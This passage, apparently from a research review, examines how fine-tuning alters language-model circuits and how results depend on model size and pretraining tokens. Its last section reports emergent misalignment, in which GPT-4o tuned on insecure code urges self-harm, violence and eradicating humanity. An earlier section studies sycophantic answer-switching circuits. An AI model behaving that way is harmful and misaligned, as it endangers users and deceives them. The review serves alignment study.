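Another approach is to run only the base model's circuit components in the tuned model and measure faithfulness. High faithfulness means these components still suffice for most of the tuned behaviour, though the tuned model may also use others.

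Researchers can also swap activations between the two models, which Prakash and colleagues call cross-model activation patching. They give both models the same prompt and copy the output of selected heads from the tuned model into the base model. If the base model then performs like the tuned one, those heads account for the improvement, and the base model's later layers can use their output. This tests where a change is located, which measuring circuit overlap cannot do.

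Overlap is also a poor way to compare models of different sizes when every circuit has the same number of edges. Li and colleagues kept 400 edges for every model in their Liverpool study. Under Senthil Kumar's graph definition, GPT-2 Small has 2,041 edges and Qwen3-4B has 43,993, so two random sets of 400 edges would share about 20% of their edges in GPT-2 Small but only 0.9% in Qwen3-4B.

Chance overlap is a smaller problem than comparing the same number of edges in models whose circuits differ in size. Suppose the true circuit has 200 edges in the small model and 2,000 in the large one, and fine-tuning keeps every edge but shuffles their order of importance. The small model's top 400 edges then contain the whole circuit plus 200 irrelevant edges, and about 55% of the 400 reappear after tuning. The large model's top 400 edges are only a fifth of its circuit, so about 20% reappear. The large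 model would appear to have changed far more, even though both models reused their entire circuits.

Keeping a fixed percentage of edges doesn't solve the problem. With the top 5% of edges, the overlap is about 51% for the small model and 91% for the large one, so the large model now appears to have changed far less. Complete shuffling is an extreme assumption, but the reversal shows that the cutoff can determine which model appears to have changed more.

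The definition of an edge also matters. The count of 2,041 edges treats each attention layer as having one input. Each head has three inputs (the query and key, which determine where it attends, and the value, which determines what it copies), and counting them separately for every head gives GPT-2 Small 32,491 edges. A better procedure sets a faithfulness level instead of a number of edges, finds the smallest circuit that reaches it in each model, and subtracts the overlap expected by chance.

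### The same algorithm at different sizes during pretraining

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied checkpoints from throughout the pretraining of Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data. At each checkpoint they studied, they searched for the smallest circuit that met a fixed faithfulness threshold of at least 80% of the model's performance. The models ranged from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and there were four simple tasks: indirect object identification, choosing a pronoun that matches a name, completing a date range with a later year, and making a verb agree with its subject.

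The algorithm for indirect object identification was similar at every model size that learned the task. Some heads detect that a name has appeared twice, others use this to steer attention away from the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the other name to the output. Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step depended on the expected heads. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the name movers and the heads that suppress repeated words. The circuits differed in small ways, such as the 160-million-parameter model lacking one kind of duplicate-detecting head.

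The individual heads were much less stable. In Pythia-160M, one name mover head abruptly stopped copying names partway through pretraining, and other heads took over while performance held steady. Two models, or two checkpoints of one model, can therefore implement the same algorithm with different heads, so low overlap in heads alone is not evidence of a new mechanism.

Circuits also contained more nodes in larger models. The correlation between model size and node count was 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task, though it was computed from only a few model sizes. Larger models' circuits kept more of the same nodes from checkpoint to checkpoint, which appears to support the claim that larger models change less, but the measure does not correct for chance overlap.

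Tigges and colleagues show that, on tasks easy enough for small models, larger models tend to contain the algorithms that small ones have. They say that they did not study post-training, and each Pythia model was trained on the same kind of text throughout, so their work leaves open what happens when the training objective changes.

### Circuits that persist and grow

In the entity-tracking study, Prakash and colleagues compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it, two of them fine-tuned only on arithmetic. The models read which object is in each of seven boxes and then name the contents of one box, so guessing gives 14% accuracy. The table shows each model's accuracy when the whole model runs and when only the 72 heads in the base model's circuit run.

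| Model | Fine-tuned on | Whole model | Base circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | nothing | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

The original circuit recovers at least 88% of each tuned model's accuracy, while random sets of heads recover almost none. But much of that accuracy was there before tuning. Arithmetic training improved accuracy by 16 points, of which the original circuit alone accounts for 6 or 7, and the rest depends on other components. When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in the arithmetic models from scratch, they found about 175 heads, roughly a superset of the original 72.

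The added heads do the same jobs as the old ones. In all four models, some heads work out the position of the right object in the text, others pass that position on, and a last group copies the object from that position. Copying the last group's outputs from an arithmetic-tuned model into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to the tuned model's level. Those outputs came from the larger, tuned circuit, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of improved old heads from that of added heads. It is fair to say that fine-tuning strengthened the algorithm, though the tuned models run it on more than twice as many heads.

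*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) compares the nodes and edges of circuits before and after fine-tuning, keeping only edges that score above the 95th percentile. The early layers hardly change. Fine-tuning adds nodes mostly in the middle and later layers, and the edges that appear or disappear are concentrated in the middle layers. The paper describes this as a new circuit formed by reorganising edges, a stronger description than Prakash and colleagues would give. Part of the disagreement is about the unit of comparison, because if the same heads remain but pass information along different routes, counting heads shows reuse while counting edges shows change. Because the cutoff is a fixed percentile, the amount of change it gives shouldn't be compared across model sizes.

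Fetterman (2026) found a similar mixture in malicious-code detection. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* compares how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a cybersecurity model with the same architecture, classify scripts for PowerShell, a Windows command language. In Foundation-Sec, intervening on one attention head in the first layer and three in layer 12 removed about 77% of the average margin by which the model favoured the verdict "malicious". Llama used the same first-layer head and also relied on layer 12, but a different head dominated there, and the computation was spread over more heads.

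Fetterman concludes that the security model inherited the route and that security training concentrated it. Foundation-Sec was built from the Llama 3.1 base model, not from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, through further pretraining on security text and then its own instruction tuning. The route found in both models most likely comes from their shared base model, but Fetterman did not trace the circuit there. The study also shows that a model can inherit a circuit without inheriting the behaviour. On some scripts that the security model misclassified, the layer-12 heads still produced evidence of malice, but MLP layers reversed its effect on the answer.

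### Existing circuits that post-training turns up or down

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) is the most detailed study of an alignment-related behaviour. It covers a form of sycophancy the paper calls caving, in which a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly, then switches to B when it sees the same question with a hint such as "I think the answer is B". Alignment training is usually blamed for this because human raters may prefer agreement.

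In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the researchers replaced the outputs of eight attention heads with those heads' outputs on the prompt without the hint. This reversed 69% to 92% of the answers that the hint had changed, across four kinds of hint, compared with at most 8% for random sets of eight heads. They then copied the base model's query and output weights for the relevant heads into the aligned model. If alignment had taught these heads to follow hints, this should have made the model cave to hints less often, but the rate barely changed.

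Base models cave, meaning they abandon correct answers, when they receive questions as plain text. Researchers can miss this because they usually test both base and tuned models in chat format, where most of the base models rarely give correct answers and so have few to abandon. Alignment seemed to increase caving in four models tested in chat format, but the increase disappeared or reversed in three of them in plain text. Any comparison of base and tuned circuits has the same problem, since a base model might have the circuit but not use it on an unfamiliar format.

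Very little training is needed to connect the circuit to the chat format. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing hints. The tuned model then caved at least as often as one tuned on 939,000 examples. Restoring the eight heads identified in Meta's instruct model undid 54% to 73% of the changed answers, so the separate training runs had activated largely the same heads.

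Later training adjusts how strongly hints affect the model. In the Tülu-3 and OLMo-2 pipelines, the effect of hints grew from the preference-training checkpoint to the final reinforcement-learning checkpoint in 12 of 13 tests. For an 8-billion-parameter Tülu-3 model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, Gupta and colleagues ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers. The swap moved the effect of suggested answers 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. In Tülu, the first control experiment failed the rule the researchers had set in advance because some random sets of layers worked as well, but these sets contained a layer with one of the circuit's main heads. New controls without that layer moved the effect less than 30% of the way.

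The direction of the change in susceptibility to hints depends on the training recipe. Meta's instruct model starts from the same base as the 8B Tülu-3 model but is clearly less susceptible. At 70 billion parameters, Tülu-3's reinforcement learning didn't change susceptibility, but the weight update was 45 times smaller than at 8 billion, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of size.

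Gupta and colleagues followed the behaviour up to 70 billion parameters but the circuit only up to 14 billion. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the effect was spread over more heads than in the 7B model. That fits the growth of circuits in Pythia, but a fixed limit of eight heads would also produce this result in any model with a larger circuit. Gupta and colleagues claim only that post-training did not build the heads they identified. Those heads contributed modestly to sycophancy outside multiple choice.

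The wrappers that Jain and colleagues describe are the extreme case of fine-tuning leaving an old mechanism unchanged. One of their experiments starts with a program that counts how often a given letter occurs in a string, compiled into a transformer's weights so that the researchers know exactly what the mechanism is. They then fine-tune the model to count a different letter. In some of the training data, the two counts always differ by the same number $q$, so the model can get the right answer by running its old counter and adding $q$. This fails on strings where the counts differ by any other amount.

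They also trained small transformers on artificial grammars, where the model has to learn its own counter. Fine-tuning typically added a wrapper, often in the second half of the network, and pruning a few weights or neurons could bring the old behaviour back. The experiments vary how relevant the old capability is to the new task, and model size plays no part in the main argument. A shared counter would register as reuse in any overlap score, even though the fine-tuned model has learned a rule that doesn't generalise.

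### Mechanisms that the base model lacks

In all these cases, the base model can already do something close to the task. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, study tasks that the base model performs badly, and report that for novel tasks, the parameters identified as important before tuning differ drastically from those that matter afterwards.

Chen and colleagues ran their main test on Mistral-7B. They chose 20% of its weights by estimated importance, trained only those, and measured accuracy on the new task. If fine-tuning builds on the old mechanism, the weights that looked important in the base model should have been good ones to train. To forecast the mechanism after fine-tuning, they took a tiny training step on 1% of the data and extrapolated the resulting change in importance scores.

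| Weights trained | Logical reasoning | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| All | 69% | 16% |
| Random 20% | 88% | 44% |
| 20% important in the base model | 87% | 56% |
| 20% forecast to be important after tuning | 99% | 99% |

On logical reasoning, choosing which weights to train by their importance in the base model was no better than choosing at random. On arithmetic, it was somewhat better than random but far worse than using Chen and colleagues' forecast, and its performance fell sharply as the sums became longer. This evidence is indirect because the table measures how well training went, not how much two circuits overlap. The poor result for training all the weights suggests that the training settings mattered a great deal. Chen and colleagues also analyzed the circuits themselves and report that their forecast resembled the fully tuned model's circuit more than the base model's circuit did.

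They repeated the accuracy and running-time comparison on models with 13 billion and 30 billion total parameters, where the forecast still worked best. This doesn't show whether the larger base models contained more of the final mechanism. If larger models hold more reusable mechanisms, fewer tasks should be new to them, and the gap between choosing by present importance and by forecast importance should narrow with size. The paper's data might show this, but its authors studied a different question.

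### Training can make a circuit smaller

A circuit's size depends partly on training. Senthil Kumar removed the least important edges from a model step by step, training a LoRA adapter after each cut to reproduce the original model's outputs through the remaining edges. The experiment covered four simple tasks and eight models, from GPT-2 Small up to 4 billion parameters. The resulting circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than those found by edge attribution patching in the original models, and smaller in 30 of 32 combinations of task and model. The two exceptions involved the two smallest models, on different tasks, which is too little evidence to support a claim about model size.

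At the median, a circuit found in the original model contained all the edges of the condensed circuit, compared with 8% for a random set of edges. So training concentrated the behaviour in connections that the model already relied on. Because the weights on those connections changed, the overlap doesn't prove that they compute the same thing as before.

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the task, without the pruning, also shrank circuits to about half their size, but in Prakash and colleagues' arithmetic-tuned models, the entity-tracking circuit more than doubled in size. The studies differ in task, search method, and whether training targeted the task, so these results don't contradict each other. Fine-tuning evidently has no fixed effect on circuit size. In both cases, the overlap between the circuits before and after fine-tuning will look lower than the phrase "the same circuit" suggests.

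### The missing comparison across sizes

| Study | Sizes in the circuit work | Circuits before and after tuning? | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues | 70M to 2.8B | No, pretraining only | Same algorithms, larger circuits |
| Prakash and colleagues | 7B | Yes | Not tested |
| Jain and colleagues | Small synthetic models | Yes | Not the variable |
| *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* | Several models | Yes | Compares different models, not a controlled range of sizes |
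| Gupta and colleagues | 2B to 14B | Yes | More heads involved at 14B |
| Fetterman | 8B | Two tuned relatives | Not tested |
| Senthil Kumar | 0.1B to 4B | Yes | Several sizes, with the main results pooled |
| Chen and colleagues | 7B | Yes | Larger models tested for accuracy and cost only |

None of these studies measures how the match between base and tuned circuits changes across several sizes of one model family. Pythia would suit this measurement because its models share the same training data and Tigges and colleagues have already mapped some of the base circuits. The OLMo 2 family would add sizes up to 32 billion parameters and real post-training.

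The experiment would fine-tune every size on the same data, with a learning rate adjusted for width, and compare models at equal improvement over their base versions. It would find the smallest circuit that reaches, say, 80% faithfulness in each base and tuned model. If these have $n_b$ and $n_t$ edges out of $E$, and share $s$, a chance-corrected overlap is

$$\frac{s - n_b n_t/E}{\min(n_b,n_t) - n_b n_t/E},$$

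which is 0 for unrelated circuits and 1 when one contains the other. The circuit finder is noisy, so the researchers would also run it twice on the same base model with different prompts. And since heads trade places even in ordinary pretraining, they would need a control model that simply continues pretraining for the same number of steps.

A study across model sizes would need to measure circuit overlap and, more importantly, the share of the improvement that the base circuit produces when it runs alone in the tuned model. In the arithmetic-tuned Llama models, that share was 6 or 7 of 16 points. Under the reuse explanation, it should rise with model size. Swapping activations at each size would show whether the rest of the improvement comes from recruited heads or from MLP layers that use old signals in a new way.

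The choice of tasks matters as much as the choice of model sizes. Indirect object identification would probably show strong reuse at every size, since even a model with 160 million parameters learns it. A useful set would include a task that only the larger base models can do, one that none can do, and refusal of harmful requests, with prompts in both plain text and chat format. Current circuit methods explain one predicted token at a time, so for refusal they could cover the first word of the answer and little of what follows.

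## Controlled experiments that separate pretraining tokens from parameter count

Even a good circuit study across model sizes would not explain why results differ between sizes, because parameter count rarely varies alone. A base model's parameter count $N$ and pretraining token count $T$ determine its tokens per parameter, $\tau = T/N$. An experiment that holds one of these three quantities fixed and varies another must therefore also change the third.

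Every model in the Pythia family was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is about 4,300 tokens per parameter at 70 million parameters and 107 at 2.8 billion. If fine-tuning changes the larger model less, the reason could be that it has 40 times as many parameters or that it was trained on one-fortieth as many tokens per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a developer with a fixed amount of computing power should train on roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Developers now often go far beyond this, because small models take less compute to run and keep improving with longer pretraining. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of up to 60,000 tokens per parameter for such models. The token counts in the table come from *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), except for Pythia's.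 For the OLMo models and Amber, another open model, the table gives the count at the last checkpoint tested in that paper.

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.3 trillion | 107 |
| Amber-7B | 1.3 trillion | 190 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.8 trillion | 260 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 3.9 trillion | 560 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| OLMo-1B | 3.1 trillion | 3,100 |
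| Pythia-70M | 0.3 trillion | 4,300 |

A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same 15 trillion tokens as Llama-3-8B would have seen only 214 per parameter.

### Fine-tuning one model after different amounts of pretraining

Springer and colleagues held model size fixed by fine-tuning checkpoints of one model, OLMo-1B, taken after 0.04, 0.5, 1.5, 1.9, 2.4 and 3.1 trillion pretraining tokens. They instruction-tuned each checkpoint on Anthropic-HH, a set of 180,000 requests with preferred answers. The recipe was the same except for the learning rate. They tried seven values per checkpoint and kept the one that scored best on AlpacaEval, in which another model judges how well the answers follow instructions.

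The base model improved at every checkpoint, but the tuned model did not. After tuning, the checkpoint with about 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the one with about 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on general tests such as ARC, a set of school science questions. It performed about as well as the checkpoint with 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. Instruction tuning on a second dataset, TULU, also gave worse results when pretraining went beyond 2.5 trillion tokens. When they tuned the model to answer questions about images, that skill kept improving with longer pretraining, while some general abilities got worse.

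The effect is small, and in the public models it rests mostly on the last checkpoint of OLMo-1B. Springer and colleagues saw no such fall in their 7-billion-parameter OLMo model up to 3 trillion tokens. This may be because the 7B model was larger, or because it had seen only about 430 tokens per parameter, whereas OLMo-1B began to get worse at about 2,500. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because the 7B model would need about 17.5 trillion tokens to reach the same ratio.

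### The same weight change can do more damage

To find out why longer pretraining hurts, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens. They first added random noise to the finished weights, using the same amount for every token count. The more tokens a model was pretrained on, the more the noise damaged its predictions on ordinary web text. With large enough noise, models pretrained on more tokens performed worse than those pretrained on fewer, even though they had performed better before the noise was added.

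Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. In the 30M model, the distance between the base and tuned weights was roughly proportional to the learning rate and barely depended on how long pretraining lasted. Updates of about the same size therefore did more damage to the models pretrained for longer. Springer and colleagues call this progressive sensitivity.

This makes it hard to compare models by relative weight change, because two models of the same size could have the same value while one had lost far more of its original abilities. It also affects the earlier estimate that post-training shifted the predictions of Qwen2.5-7B 0.4 to 0.7 times as much as those of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which assumed that both models were equally sensitive to random updates. If the 0.5B model saw more tokens per parameter, as it would have if both trained on the same text, a random update probably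 affects it more. In that case, the ratio is lower than estimated.

Springer and colleagues explain progressive sensitivity with a toy model, a network of two $d \times d$ weight matrices multiplied together. Pretraining teaches it a set of features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning feature $n$, which has strength $\sigma_n$, reduces the pretraining error by $\sigma_n^2$. Now add random noise with variance $\gamma^2$ to every weight. Each matrix holds the feature at a strength of $\sqrt{\sigma_n}$ and multiplies the noise in the other matrix by it. Across both matrices, this adds an expected error of $2d\gamma^2\sigma_n$. The net effect of learning the feature and then adding noise is therefore

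$$2d\gamma^2\sigma_n - \sigma_n^2 = (2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n.$$

This is positive when $\sigma_n < 2d\gamma^2$, so the feature does more harm than good below that threshold. With $d=100$ and $\gamma=0.05$, the threshold is 0.5. Strong features are worth learning even if noise will follow, but the weak ones that the network learns late in pretraining are not.

In the toy model, a feature that pretraining has not learned stays at zero throughout fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can only rescale existing features. Longer pretraining provides more features to reuse. But when the new task needs different strengths, each additional feature also adds about $(\sigma_n^{\text{ft}} - \sigma_n^{\text{pre}})^2$ to the damage to the model's original abilities, where the two terms are the feature's strengths in the new task and in pretraining. This damage therefore grows with pretraining even though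 fine-tuning relies entirely on reuse. The popular claim assumes that a model with more reusable mechanisms will change less, but in the toy model the opposite happens. Because the toy model can't build new features by design, it provides no evidence about how often real networks do.

In practice, developers adjust the learning rate, which can hide the effect. Springer and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each of their 30M models. With long pretraining, predictions on web text still got worse after fine-tuning on four of the six tasks they show, including school mathematics and Python code. Performance on the new task got worse in only two. A smaller learning rate can protect the original abilities, but the model often learns the new task less well.

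### The learning rate as a rival explanation

The public OLMo-1B checkpoints differ in learning rate as well as token count, because developers usually lower the learning rate as pretraining goes on. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) argues that this decay causes catastrophic overtraining. The argument depends on sharpness, which is the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ becomes unstable when sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$, because each step overshoots the minimum. In many networks, sharpness rises during training until it reaches this limit and then stays near it. Halving the learning rate doubles the limit, so the model can settle in a sharper minimum, which fine-tuning can more easily push it out of. Rofin and colleagues note that nobody has proved that language models follow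 this pattern, though some evidence fits it.

They also tuned four different 1-billion-parameter models on Anthropic-HH at a range of learning rates and compared them at the same training loss. Higher rates lowered scores more on six tests of general ability and rotated the main directions of the activations further from those of the base model. In OLMo-1B, the rotation from a single step grew in proportion to the step size, while the reduction in loss grew more slowly. Larger steps therefore changed the model more for the same reduction in loss. Since all four models have about the same parameter count, size does not explain these differences.

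Some of the evidence fits the decay explanation. Marek and colleagues pretrained 6-million-parameter models on English at different learning rates, stopping each at the same loss, and then fine-tuned them on Spanish until they all reached the same Spanish loss. Models pretrained at a high learning rate forgot less English.

Other results suggest that learning rate decay isn't the whole cause. In their controlled experiments, Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in every pretraining run, so long and short runs ended at the same rate. The longer runs still produced more sensitive models, but they also spent more steps at low rates, which might have made the models sharper. When the weights changed a lot, the loss rose considerably more than sharpness predicts. Sharpness describes the loss only close to the base model, and fine-tuning can move the weights well beyond that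 region.

A more gradual transition to fine-tuning can also reduce the damage. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested a method that starts with the pretraining loss and gradually replaces it with the instruction-tuning loss. Compared with an abrupt switch, this reduced the penalty for long pretraining while keeping performance on the new task high. Mixing a constant share of pretraining text into the fine-tuning data had a similar effect. A checkpoint's fragility therefore depends partly on how developers fine-tune it.

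*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) examined how small disturbances during fine-tuning changed the outcome for BERT checkpoints from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. Longer pretraining could make the results less stable in BERT and in the larger text-generating models the paper tested, although it had made them more stable in small vision models.

### Further pretraining on new data

Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, varied the number of tokens in two successive stages of pretraining. The first stage used general web text. In the second, they either continued on code or mathematics, or enlarged the model and continued on the same web text. They ran more than 450 experiments on base models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters. The loss $L$ after the second stage followed

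$$L = A\,D_1^{-\alpha_1}\,D_2^{-\alpha_2+\alpha_3\log D_1} + E,$$

where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the token counts of the two stages and the other symbols are positive constants. For any fixed $D_1$, the loss falls as $D_2$ grows. The rate of improvement depends on the exponent $\alpha_2 - \alpha_3\log D_1$, which gets smaller as the first stage gets longer. A base model pretrained for longer therefore starts the second stage with a lower loss but gains less from each additional token. Liew and Kato call this saturation.

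In one experiment, Liew and Kato doubled a 0.5B model to 1 billion parameters after either 9 billion or 74 billion tokens of initial training. After 148 billion tokens of further training, the version with more initial training had a loss 0.0083 lower than the other. After 258 billion tokens, its lead had shrunk to 0.0043. The formula predicts that the version with less initial training will eventually overtake the other. Liew and Kato looked for this crossover in very long runs but found no clear evidence of it, partly because random variation between runs was as large as the differences they were trying to measure.

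Liew and Kato's results only partly support those of Springer and colleagues. Both studies found that long pretraining makes a model less adaptable, but Liew and Kato found diminishing returns where Springer and colleagues found a decline. Liew and Kato measured how well models learned the second dataset, but not how much they forgot of the first. Their second stage used billions of tokens, whereas instruction tuning typically uses millions or fewer, so their formula doesn't apply to alignment training.

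Liew and Kato's experiments help explain why a long first stage of training slows later learning. During further training on code, models with longer first stages had larger gradients, which fits the idea that they sit in a more sensitive region, but measurements of sharpness showed no clear trend. Liew and Kato also started the second stage from checkpoints saved before the learning rate had decayed. For code, the saturation term $\alpha_3$ was 0.004 with or without the decay. For models enlarged by copying layers, it fell from 0.017 with the decay to 0.009 without it. Decay may cause some of the saturation, but a long first stage slows later learning even without it.

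### Forgetting as a function of model size

Forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on new data. If larger models change less, they should forget less, and several studies find that they do. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) found that forgetting follows a simple formula based on model size, the number of fine-tuning tokens, and the share of pretraining data mixed into them. Smaller models tuned on scientific papers lost up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining, while larger ones kept more. Mixing in 1% of pretraining data reduced forgetting. Larger models in this study also needed more pretraining tokens, so size and token count rose together.

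*Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-7B forgot substantially less than Qwen2.5-0.5B across all language pairs. But the two models probably also differ in tokens per parameter.

Other studies have found different results. *CapTrack* (2026) grouped models from different families into small, medium and large, and found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting for most abilities. The clearest exception was citing sources, where small models lost more. Pooling families could hide a trend within each one. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists a study by Luo and colleagues in which larger models forgot more knowledge and reasoning. One possible reason is that the same learning rate affects wide models more strongly.

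The disagreement predates current language models. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) reviews proofs that larger linear models forget less, and an experiment in which training neural networks for longer removed the advantage of size. Its own results suggest that the effect of size on forgetting depends on whether the network keeps learning new features, as it does in the feature-learning limit but not in the lazy limit.

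Marek and colleagues came closest to separating pretraining tokens from parameter count. They started from an estimate that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter. By that estimate, a model with 6 million parameters can hold no more than about 3 megabytes. After 100 billion tokens, or 17,000 per parameter, it has little room left, so learning something new means overwriting something old.

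In one experiment, researchers pretrained models on English and tuned them on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their predictions on English text. With a weak penalty, every model learned Spanish to the target level but forgot a lot of English. With a strong penalty, small models and models with long pretraining couldn't reach the target within 100 passes through the data. When all the models had 6 million parameters, those pretrained on more tokens forgot more. Larger models forgot less than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss.

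The second comparison still varies both model size and token count, because a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach the same loss. Marek and colleagues also trained models on educational web text across a full grid of sizes and token counts, then fine-tuned them on mathematics. They again report the result at equal pretraining loss, where larger models forgot less. Penalizing changes in the model's predictions on pretraining text reduced forgetting much more than increasing model size did.

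Their explanation also means that forgetting can't be used to measure reuse. Fine-tuning can add new mechanisms to a large model with spare capacity without damaging the old ones, but in a model with no spare capacity it has to overwrite them. A larger model that forgets less might therefore be reusing more of its mechanisms or building more new ones. Capacity could also explain the noise experiments, because changing a weight destroys more information if the model stores more in each weight.

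### Size and tokens together

| | Fewer pretraining tokens | More pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer parameters | Tested. Weaker base models that lose less when tuned, such as OLMo-1B at 1.5 trillion tokens | Tested. Better base models that lose more, such as OLMo-1B at 3.1 trillion tokens and the 6M models of Marek and colleagues |
| More parameters | Tested only in small models. Less forgetting than in smaller models with the same pretraining loss | Partly tested. No fall after tuning in the 7B OLMo model up to 3 trillion tokens, but only about 430 tokens per parameter |

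At a fixed size, models pretrained on more tokens are more fragile under fine-tuning. They probably also reuse more of what they learned in pretraining, since Aghajanyan and colleagues found that a RoBERTa model pretrained for longer could learn new tasks with fewer trainable parameters. Their weights do not clearly change less, because the update in the 30M model was about the same length at every token count. The toy model of Springer and colleagues predicts that reuse and fragility rise together.

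The effect of more parameters at a fixed token count is less certain. Larger models usually forget less, and post-training often changes their weights proportionally less. But they also have fewer tokens per parameter and more spare capacity, and either could reduce forgetting without any additional mechanism reuse. Tigges and colleagues found that circuits for simple tasks appeared after similar numbers of tokens in Pythia models of different sizes. For those tasks, at least, the number of training tokens seems to matter more than the number of parameters.

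Pythia could fill in the table directly. At 7.5 billion tokens, the 70M model has seen 107 tokens per parameter, the same as the 2.8B model at 300 billion. Fine-tuning both sizes at both token counts would give these ratios:

| | 7.5 billion tokens | 300 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 107 | 4,300 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.7 | 107 |

If fragility depends only on tokens per parameter, the two models with 107 tokens per parameter should lose about the same amount. If size independently protects a model, the 2.8B model should lose less. Measuring circuit overlap in all four models would show whether reuse follows the same pattern. The existing Pythia checkpoints aren't quite enough for this, because those at 7.5 billion tokens come from early in a long run, before the learning rate had decayed. Researchers would need to pretrain the short runs separately, each with a complete learning-rate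 schedule.

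## Behavioural experiments: how far narrow fine-tuning spreads at different sizes

Fine-tuning can make a model forget, and it can also change how the model behaves on requests unrelated to its new training data. Several experiments found more of this spread in larger models, although one might expect less if larger models change less internally.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. The tuned model wrote insecure code, but it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated eradicating humanity. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment.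 *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their work, notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after training on secure code. It also did not appear when the same kind of insecure code was framed as educational, so vulnerable code alone was evidently not enough to cause it.

Betley and colleagues measured the effect by repeatedly asking eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues picked those eight questions after seeing which gave interesting behaviour. The misalignment rate was 20% on the eight questions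 and 6% on the 48 that Betley and colleagues had preregistered.

### Why a narrow task could have a broad effect

A programmer who hands over vulnerable code without saying so is malicious or careless, and a base model probably already represents such a trait. If fine-tuning reuses that representation by strengthening it, even a small update will change every behaviour that depends on the trait, along with the code. A larger base model might also connect the trait to more behaviours, in which case fine-tuning could change the model less internally but affect more of its behaviour.

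Experiments with reinforcement learning give some support to this account. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. A reward is a single number, so it gives the model very little information from which to build a new character, unlike the thousands of written examples of a bad adviser used in supervised tuning. The model still became broadly misaligned in many of the settings they tried, and they suggest that the training drew on a representation the model already had.

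Strengthening a general trait also seems to be the easier solution for the optimiser. Earlier work by Soligo and colleagues, cited in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), found that a generally misaligned model was easier to reach than one that misbehaves only within the training domain. Zhang and colleagues then looked for a narrow solution by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with five learning-rate schedules. Some schedules repeatedly raised the rate to push the model out of whatever solution it had settled into. None of the five gave clearly better alignment at the same or lower training loss.

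*Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues instead that fine-tuning on bad data simply wears away the safety training, so that behaviour from pretraining shows through. Schreiber and Goldstein cite its finding that the misaligned model's activations are close to the base model's along one alignment direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.90. But emergent misalignment also occurs in models with little safety training to lose. Wang and colleagues repeated their supervised experiments on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful queries, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

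Refusals also survive the fine-tuning. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o, the tuned model still refused 98.1% of the requests in StrongREJECT, a set of harmful prompts, compared with 99.0% before tuning. Its accuracy on a separate test of deception fell from 51% to 27%. Weakened refusals therefore can't explain the change in behaviour.

### Insecure code in 13 models

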